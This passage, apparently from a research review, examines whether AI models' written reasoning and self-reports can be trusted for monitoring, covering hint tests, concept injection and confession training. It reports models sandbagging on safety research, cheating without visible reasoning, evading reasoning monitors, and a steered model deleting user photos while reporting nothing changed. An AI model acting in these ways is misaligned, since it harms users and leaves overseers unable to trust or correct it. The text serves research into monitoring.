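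Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the hint test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the hint can shape the written steps without being named. They tried other measures of faithfulness on reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. For some models, these measures rated more than half of it as faithful, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. A monitor looking for the hint's influence would still have missed it in those texts if it could not recognise that the steps came from the hint.

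The hint studies support the conclusion, which METR also accepts, that a factor can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The points above count against the strongest reading of these studies, which is Anthropic's conclusion, in its own summary, that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". Leaving a factor out does not show that the model hid it, because the model may never have needed to write it down.

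A model's stated reasoning may not show what it has inferred about its user, because guessing that someone is elderly or short of money takes very little work. LLaMa2Chat-13B did it without writing any reasoning. When a chatbot softens its advice because the user seems upset, that cue is closer to an easy hint, which a model can use without writing out the steps, than to a hard one. By METR's argument, stated reasoning is more likely to reveal a many-step plan to change somebody's mind, since the model would probably have to write parts of the plan down.

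A long task can also contain an easy decision. AISI's security challenges require a lot of reasoning, but deciding to look up the answer does not, which may be why models could cheat without writing anything about it. OpenAI found another example in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On coding tasks presented as safety research, the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list, compared with 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the underperformance, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and usually at most a brief ethical doubt about the task. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the model might find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them, and said there was no evidence that the underperformance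 was strategic.

### How much can late-2026 models do without writing?

METR's argument applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning, and there are fewer of these than in 2025. AISI estimated how much models can do without it by giving them mathematics problems and not letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, so they don't directly show how long a plan a model could make without writing it down. They do suggest that METR's hard hints might be easy for GPT-6 Astra.

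OpenAI ran hint-type tests on GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on the new model, mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote none or almost none. When it wrote at length, most of the difference disappeared. Two tests were exceptions. In one of them, on health questions, the added material was a patient's opinion. It shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". However, GPT-6 Astra's final answers in that test cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a user reading only the answer would have been somewhat better informed than with the earlier model.

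The newer models also have more control over what they write. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent ones did so better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both findings show what models can do, often when told to, but not how often they do it in normal use. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could not hide the working for a difficult task inside innocent-looking text. This supports the core of METR's argument, since a model that still needs to write its reasoning down apparently still has to do so legibly.

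Reading a model's reasoning may also make a monitor less accurate. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, as Exame reports. OpenAI's system card does not explain the result or give the number of records. The reasoning may have contained plausible justifications that the monitor accepted. The two models, which come from the same family, may also have the same blind spots, though that alone would not explain why adding the reasoning raised the miss rate. Monitors usually do better when they can read the reasoning, as in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

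Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If future generations show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text.

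## Can a language model report its own internal states?

A supervisor who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning can still ask the model directly what it is thinking about, or whether something is wrong. A *self-report* is anything a system says about its own reasoning, conduct or internal state. Chatbots would probably give fluent self-reports even without any access to their internal states, because they learned to write from text in which people often describe their thoughts and feelings. If a chatbot writes that it keeps thinking about the sea, the supervisor cannot tell from that sentence alone whether its activations contain anything about the sea.

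*Introspection* means reporting an internal state by a process that depends on that state, and not only on the visible text. To tell introspection from invention, researchers need to know the state independently of the model's report. In the hint test, they address a similar problem by inserting a known cause into the prompt. Lindsey (2026) inserted the state itself into the model's activations in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

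### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, is a form of steering. To get a direction for the word "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. Next, in a conversation unrelated to bread, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. The model then had to say whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey steered one layer with the "bread" direction at one of four strengths, from just before the question through the model's answer. In the control trials, the model read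 the same text without steering.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and did not mention the concept before claiming to detect it. If the concept were bread, for example, a model that denied noticing anything, started talking about bread, and then corrected itself would fail.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, neither model reported an injected thought.

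*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a 20% success rate means about 10 successes. That is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 33%, and choosing the best of many combinations tends to inflate the result. Zero false alarms in 100 control trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Guessing still would not explain these results, because a model that said "yes" at random often enough to pass a fifth of the injection trials would also have said it in the control trials, and would almost never have named the right word.

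How the model failed depended on the strength of the injection. It usually didn't detect a weak one. When the injection was too strong, the concept took over the reply, so a model injected with "dust" wrote about a faint speck as if one were in front of it. In some trials, the model denied an injection that had clearly affected its reply. With "ocean" injected, for example, it said there was no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

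In ordinary use, nobody tells a chatbot that thoughts may be injected into it. When Lindsey left out this explanation and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies, however, showed signs of introspection.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state's influence on the report must be *internal*, so that the model is not just inferring its state from what it has already written. And the report must come from a *metacognitive representation*, meaning that the model has internally represented something about its own state before or while describing it.

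| Condition | A report that fails it | What the injection test does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model claims knowledge it lacks | Requires the right concept |
| Grounding | The model correctly calls itself a neural network, because it learned to say so | Compares injection trials with control trials |
| Internality | The model notices from its own sentences that it keeps mentioning a bridge | Requires detection before any mention of the concept |
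| Metacognitive representation | The model starts with "I am thinking about" and an injected urge fills in "love" | Asks whether there is an injected thought at all |

The bridge in the table comes from a demonstration version of Claude that Anthropic released in 2024, which researchers had steered toward the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), that model did not seem to be aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly.

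Lindsey says that the experiments do not directly demonstrate the fourth condition. The indirect argument is that a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce the sentence "yes, I detect an injected thought". To answer "yes", the model must have represented in some form that something was unusual. This argument fails if injection makes models more likely to say "yes" to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not increase the share of "yes" answers.

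Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, but filled in the answer "bread" for it. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually apologised and called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept "bread" into the activations from before the answer, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and in one case made up a story to explain it. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect. Claude was apparently checking its earlier activations, so someone who could alter them could make it claim a word it had not chosen.

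### Does a report have to beat an outside observer?

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a less demanding, "lightweight" conception of introspection, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. For example, a model would qualify if it wrote a sentence, noticed that the sentence was rather wild and concluded that its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, must be high.

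Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. By contrast, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that people know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*.

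Song and colleagues turn privileged access into a practical standard. A model introspects only if its process for learning about its internal state is more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. A self-report that fails this standard may be correct, but a supervisor could have learned the same thing from another model without using more computation.

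Song and colleagues applied the standard to temperature, using two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a prompt for a crazy sentence and "low" after a prompt for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Other models given the same sentences did no worse than the model that had written them, and none did better than chance.

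This work came out two months before Lindsey's, and Lindsey finds the stricter definition more compelling than the lightweight one. Whether Claude meets the stricter definition in the injection test depends on what the third party can see. The text before the answer is identical in injection and control trials, so someone who sees only that text cannot tell them apart, and Claude's correct reports in 20% of cases are a real advantage. Someone who can read the activations may do better than Claude. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open models reported changes to their own computation no better than chance, while simple probes detected the changes in two of them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A probe needs training, but running it takes far less computation than having the model write an answer. By this standard, self-reports are most useful to people without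 access to the activations, including nearly all operators.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether language models have privileged access at all. They disagree partly about what that access should cover. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data, such as how one would respond in some situation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes calling this self-modelling and keeping "introspection" for access to current states. The distinction matters for oversight because a model could correctly predict that it would flatter an anxious customer without being able to report that it has just classified this customer as anxious.

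### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and confirmed the basic effect. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 54% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

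The models were much worse at identifying the injected thought. Correct identification peaked at about 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple" (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect an anomaly but not its content, and that they name the right concept only because steering makes them likely to talk about it anyway. Two further results support this. When the researchers stopped injecting just before Qwen began its reply, it detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when they had injected it in the later layers. Wrong guesses also came sooner, about 12 words into the reply compared with about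 15 to 43 for right ones, possibly because steering takes time to overcome the default answer.

This objection applies to the part of Lindsey's result in which the model names the concept. Lindsey had largely conceded the point, writing that it is unsurprising for a steered model to talk about the concept once it has noticed something. That leaves detection as the only part that needs introspection, so newer tests score the parts separately. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into models that also process images, and records whether the model detects the injection, identifies the concept, and wrongly reports seeing the concept in a plain gray picture.

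Some apparent detections of injected thoughts seem to come only from a tendency to agree with strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the injection question more closely than Lindsey's did. At many layers, injected models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. Even at one of the settings where the effect looked most genuine, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. "Yes" answers to the injection question were more common, so the researchers still conclude that these models introspect. Lindsey's 20 control questions did not mention injected thoughts, so they might have missed the same tendency in Claude.

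### Altered activations or an odd prompt?

A model could also detect that a trial is odd without detecting that the oddness is inside the model itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they changed the prompt but not the activations. For instance, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi.

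Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had passed a version of the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But when the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama also reported an injected thought in many trials with an odd prompt. When Singh and colleagues explained that there could be an injected thought, an odd prompt, or nothing, and asked which applied, Llama performed close to chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B had barely detected injections in the earlier test.

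The objection applies to Lindsey's fourth condition, but not to grounding or internality. If a model responds in the same way to an odd prompt and to altered activations, it may be detecting that something is unusual without representing its own state. Singh and colleagues accept that success in the original test shows privileged access, since no one could tell from the text alone which trials contain an injection. They argue that this is not enough for introspection, because a model also works from its activations when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would reserve the word for a separate process that takes the model's own processing as its subject, and they think only evidence about the mechanism could show that such a process exists.

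The three-way test is not decisive, for two reasons. First, as Singh and colleagues point out, some prompts probably produce nearly the same activations as an injection, and even a perfectly introspective model could not tell those cases apart. Second, they did not test Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word and, in a separate trial, name an unrelated concept injected while they read it. This shows that the injected concept does not overwrite the text, but not that the models could say which of the two came from outside, which is what Singh and colleagues asked of theirs.

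Singh and colleagues also examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to predict the labels of new sentences. Models do this better than chance, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the unprocessed input does about as well. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. These results undercut the claim that models in that experiment were monitoring their activations, but they don't refute Lindsey's detection result from the injection test, because a classifier given only the input would find no difference between injection and control trials.

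The remaining claim is that some models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their activations before it shows in their text. A detector that catches a fifth of disturbances and rarely gives a false alarm would have some use, for instance in revealing that somebody has tampered with a deployed model. It would be much less useful for finding out what a chatbot has inferred about its user. The simplest mechanism *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests is a detector for activations that do not fit the context. An estimate that the user is elderly or upset, formed during an ordinary conversation, does fit the context, so such a detector would probably not respond to it.

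### Asking a model how it is doing

Ordinary states are harder to study than injected ones because researchers haven't planted them and must rely on a probe for the ground truth. Martorell (2026) at first drew an encouraging conclusion from this method in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. Small models rated their own happiness or interest from 0 to 9 during a conversation, and their ratings correlated with probe measurements of their activations, at 0.40 to 0.76 in the main model. Martorell and Bianchi are much more sceptical in a larger, revised study.

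The researchers generated 100 conversations for each of eight open models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Each conversation had ten turns and its own topic, such as meal planning, a rejected job application or a noisy café. After every turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. The original continued without the question, so earlier questions could not influence later answers.

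Models tend to give the same few numbers again and again. Martorell and Bianchi therefore did not use the digit a model would have written, but the average of the ten digits weighted by the probability the model gave each one:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

In one conversation about moving house, the most likely digit was 5 but the rating was 5.29. The decimal rating captures small differences that are lost in the written digit, and using it favors the model because a user would see only the 5.

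For each of the four states, the researchers trained a probe on replies that the model had written under contrasting instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They read the probe over the model's last ordinary reply before the question, and again as the model began to answer. They tested eight models, which gave 32 combinations of state and model. Before the question, the model's rating was significantly related to the probe reading in 13 combinations, where the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.14). As the model began to answer, the relation was significant in 19 combinations, and the probe explained 13.6% (a correlation of about 0.37).

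Asking the model about its state changed that state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe's reading at the start of the model's answer with its reading at the same position after an ordinary next message from the user, and found a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations, which is very large. Asking the model to rate the length of its last response also shifted the probed states, so the effect was not limited to questions about feelings.

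The shift does not seem to be the same size every time, because the ratings followed the earlier probe readings less closely than the later ones. If it were constant, researchers could subtract it and still learn which conversations had left the model in a better or worse state. In principle, the model could also use its earlier activations when it answers, as Claude seems to have done with "bread", but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that these models do so. Even the 13.6% may be too high, because a probe at the start of the answer could partly be picking up the number the model is about to give.

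Steering the models along a probe's direction still moved the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The ratings therefore depend causally on something inside the model and would count as introspection in Comşa and Shanahan's sense. But they are poor measurements of the state the model was asked about. In six of the seven LLaMA and Gemma models, the average rating followed the probe for some other state more closely than the probe for the state being rated.

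The earlier version probably looked better in part because ratings and probe readings both drift during a conversation, which makes them correlate even if the rating does not respond to what happens in a particular turn. The revised analysis adjusts for the turn, but Martorell and Bianchi used one wording per state, did not let the models reason first, and tested nothing larger than 27 billion parameters. The question displaced larger models in that range slightly less, but their ratings did not follow the earlier state any better. There is less evidence on much larger models. Martorell and Bianchi mention that Anthropic compared ratings with emotion probes in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and found at most moderate correlations, but Anthropic read those probes only after the question.

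When someone asks a chatbot to rate how it is doing, the number it gives describes at best a state that the question helped to create. Supervisors usually want to know what state the model was in when it wrote its previous answer, and the number is weak evidence of that. Martorell and Bianchi recommend against using a self-report to measure that earlier state until someone has shown that the report tracks it. Checking this requires access to the model's activations, but self-reports were attractive mainly because they seemed to make that access unnecessary.

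The ratings were also only weakly specific to the model. Martorell and Bianchi asked the same models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the *user* seemed. A model's ratings of itself correlated with its ratings of the user almost as closely as with its ratings of "the assistant", the same model described in the third person. For focus, the correlation with the user ratings was stronger. Both ratings may simply reflect the mood of the conversation, but a chatbot asked how it feels may partly be reporting its impression of how the user feels.

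## Why do self-reports fail, and can training make them accurate?

A language model's account of itself can fail for at least four reasons. The model may be repeating what people usually write about minds and AI assistants. Its training may have rewarded good answers without checking its reports against its states. Its developer may have trained it to deny having inner states, regardless of what states it has. And a state can change what a model does without affecting what it says about itself. These causes can combine, but they need different remedies. Removing a trained denial, for instance, helps only if the model would otherwise report accurately.

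### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Models seem to describe their own behaviour largely from general knowledge of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran nine behavioural tests on nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user disagreed. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

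When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, which is close to useless. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well (0.28). Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves worked better still (0.35). Frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

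Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, mainly made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower for themselves.

People make a similar mistake. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often attribute their behaviour to causes that had nothing to do with it. In one example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to favour the ones on the right, but none of them gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought people were drawing on general ideas about why anyone would choose something, which an onlooker could have done equally well. Answers to Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general are the equivalent of the onlooker's explanation. The comparison is limited because the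 shoppers were explaining a single choice, while the models were predicting rates over many conversations.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models give generic answers because they learn about AI assistants from text, and because neither text prediction nor training on people's preferences rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. They did not test this explanation, and some ability to report does develop without such a reward. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked published snapshots of OLMo 3 32B, taken throughout its training, which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model got 89.6% right, although nobody had trained it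 to report such changes. It got only 37.7% right when the researchers intervened at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so a poor score at one layer does not show a general inability.

The same probe also beat chance (37.2% against 11.1%) on the untrained network, whose weights were random. A probe's success therefore does not by itself show that the model is withholding information.

### A circuit that answers "no"

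Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that determine whether it reports an injected concept. They found "gate" features, patterns of activation that push the model toward answering "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. A very large number of other features each respond weakly to particular injected directions and suppress the gates, and if the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

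The training that made Gemma and OLMo-3.1-32B deny injections by default also made their occasional "yes" informative. Before that training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo's false alarms fell to roughly zero only after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

Models may be more reluctant to report injections by default than they need to be. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. At these rates, about nine in ten "yes" answers would be correct in an experiment where half the trials contain an injection. But if somebody tampered with only one conversation in a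 thousand, fewer than one in a hundred "yes" answers would be correct, because almost all of them would come from untouched conversations.

### A pain signal that models act on but do not report

Removing a model's trained denial does not always produce an accurate report, as Ferrara (2026) found in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. The experiment used a direction in activation space that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had obtained by comparing activations for descriptions of pain with activations for matched descriptions of sadness, fear and other experiences. The direction is labelled "pain", which does not imply that the model feels anything. It tracks more than the topic, because it responds about twice as strongly to pain described in the first person as to the same pain described in the third person.

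Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new message, Ferrara asked whether anything had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. The experiment used 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four injection strengths. Ferrara also tested Qwen with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that earlier researchers had trained to remove the model's denial of feelings.

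A model might name pain without detecting any internal state, so the experiment included several controls:

- In *sham runs*, Ferrara asked the same questions without injecting anything, to see how often a model reports a state for no reason.
- Random directions, scaled to disrupt the model's output as much as the pain direction did, showed whether a model was only noticing disruption.
- In the *text-only* comparison, the model saw the same conversation, including the answer it had written under the injection, but with no direction added. Anything it reported there must have come from the words.

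Testing pain, sadness and fear in three model set-ups, with three wordings and four strengths, gave 108 conditions. In 106 of them, there was no task out of 120 where the model named the injected emotion with the state present but not from the text alone. Zero out of 120 is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5%, so the state added less than 2.5 percentage points to how often the model could name the emotion from the altered text. The other two conditions had one such task each. Ferrara tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B separately, with and without its own adapter, and it never named pain in 2,880 trials.

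The information was still present when the model was about to answer. A probe at that point distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text-only conversations. Removing Qwen's denial did not help either. Under one wording, the 7B model with the adapter replaced its default answer of "nothing" with another default, reporting a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, including the sham runs.

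Ferrara repeated the test with the direction active throughout the question and the answer, because the models had previously answered after the injection stopped. At about the strength used in the original pain research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The injection had apparently made it name pain whatever it was judging. The Qwen models named pain in at most 3.9% of reports at that strength, while unsteered copies reading their answers identified pain in 15% to 79%. Reading the Qwen models' output was therefore a better way to detect the state than asking them about it.

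The injected state also changed behaviour. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between two buttons, one of which deleted the user's photographs. The table shows how often the model without an adapter chose deletion.

| Injected direction | Other button turns on a desk lamp | Other button does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pain | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| Sadness | 29.2% | 55.9% |
| Fear | 3.2% | 2.0% |
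| Random | 22.5% | 18.8% |

The effect is specific to pain only when the alternative is the lamp. In a related task, where Ferrara described the harmful button as relieving the model's pain, button order also had a large effect. Under the pain direction, the model deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when that button was described first and 15.8% when it was described second. Still, after 373 harmful choices in that task, the model never named pain or reported that anything had changed.

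These are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from two families, and larger models may report more. Claude sometimes named the injected concepts in Lindsey's tests, though most of those were not emotions. When Ferrara injected joy, calm or the ocean into Qwen, one of the models he tested, its answer probabilities shifted slightly toward the injected concept. But a model of this size can be in a state that makes it delete someone's photographs and still answer, if asked, that nothing is different.

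### Training a model to report its state

Ferrara also trained new adapters to name the injected state. The training used 80 tasks in which the text was identical in every condition, so only the activations could reveal the answer. On 40 new tasks, the adapters were right 100% of the time. This supports the idea that missing feedback is part of the problem, since the models learned to report the state once their reports were checked against it during training.

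The skill barely extended to other states. Ferrara trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five others, including sadness, anger and calm. With the wording used in training, Qwen named the new states in 0% to 6% of trials and Llama in none. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time and called anger "fear" in 70% of trials. For a supervisor, this could be worse than a default denial, because a wrong label sounds like the result of introspection. The adapters might have detected more than they could express, since training never rewarded them for using the other labels. When Ferrara simply asked Qwen how it felt, a wording not used in training, it named anger correctly in 51% of trials.

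Training can also produce accurate reports that do not depend on the state. A model might learn that complaints in the conversation usually go with a high reading on some internal measure, and base its report on the complaints. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found this pattern after ordinary training on correct reports. The models' reports matched their activations on unaltered inputs but mostly failed to reflect changes that researchers made directly to the activations. Including such changes in training largely fixed this. Ferrara's identical texts serve the same purpose.

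Predictions of general behaviour are harder to train. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised. But the training also changed their behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly about how they had behaved before it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a report to a property of a single reply because that property is present in the activations that produce the reply. A model can only memorise a rate across thousands of conversations, since no one set of activations contains it.

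### Does training reveal a capacity or install a detector?

Rivera and Africa's results in *Steering Awareness* (2025) suggest that training can make models better at reporting injected concepts, though some models still miss many of them. They trained seven models using 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The two weakest detected only 43% and 50%. None of the models gave false alarms on unaltered inputs.

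Rivera and Africa built all these vectors in the same way, so even a new concept was a fairly familiar kind of injection. When they tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors built by other methods, it detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in a direction similar to the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of those that did not. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. Their training data also included random vectors that the model had to ignore, which may have narrowed what the model could detect.

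Before training, Gemma already transformed injected vectors in much the same way as it did afterward, so training seems to have redirected an existing computation toward a new report. Macar and colleagues have stronger evidence for a hidden capacity. They trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations on every input, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts without causing false alarms. Because the vector is always the same, it cannot itself detect whether someone has injected a concept, so the rest of the network must already do that.

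Singh and colleagues accept that the vector mainly changes how readily the model reports, but say the underlying signal may still be ordinary anomaly detection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. For a supervisor, this disagreement matters less than which changes the model can detect. Lindsey thinks the most ordinary explanation of Claude's results is that it has a collection of narrow circuits, each supporting one kind of report.

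Rivera and Africa's training also did damage. Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the adapter by a tenth recovered some of the loss. Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. The trained models were also easier to steer toward wrong answers than the originals, so being able to report an intervention did not help them resist it.

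### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report on their conduct instead of their internal states. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message can ask it for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task isn't penalized for admitting it.

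OpenAI tested this on tasks that differed from the training data and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and then did not confess in 4.4% of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If so, a model that broke instructions in a fifth of cases would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI found that almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake.

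The reward model usually has no true account to compare against, so it rewards accounts backed by evidence. OpenAI argues that an honest account is generally easier to support than an invented one. That is plausible for conduct that leaves evidence, such as tampering with a test. But if a chatbot recommends a cheaper holiday because it has inferred that the user is poor, it may have no broken instruction to confess, and the text may contain nothing for the reward model to check.

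Admissions seem to generalize further than Ferrara's emotion labels. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), some trained reports named a general behaviour, such as giving false information, although the training examples contained only particular falsehoods. Admissions may transfer more easily because the model can use the same form of answer for many kinds of conduct, while naming a new emotion requires connecting that state to its own word.

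Models can also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about these traits, and two Qwen models on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. A supervisor would need other evidence to tell which ones were.

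### Having another model read the activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. These *activation oracles* do not require the examined model to report on itself. The researchers trained them on hidden system prompts, simple yes-or-no classifications and predictions of nearby text, then applied them to models with secrets that had not been part of this training.

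One of these models had learned to tailor its answers to users of one gender while denying knowing their gender. Even an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions identified the gender with 91% accuracy at its best training setting, but with only 65% at the next best. Another model gave hints about a word it would not say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Oracles for three open models recovered about 14% of secret facts about invented people, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%.

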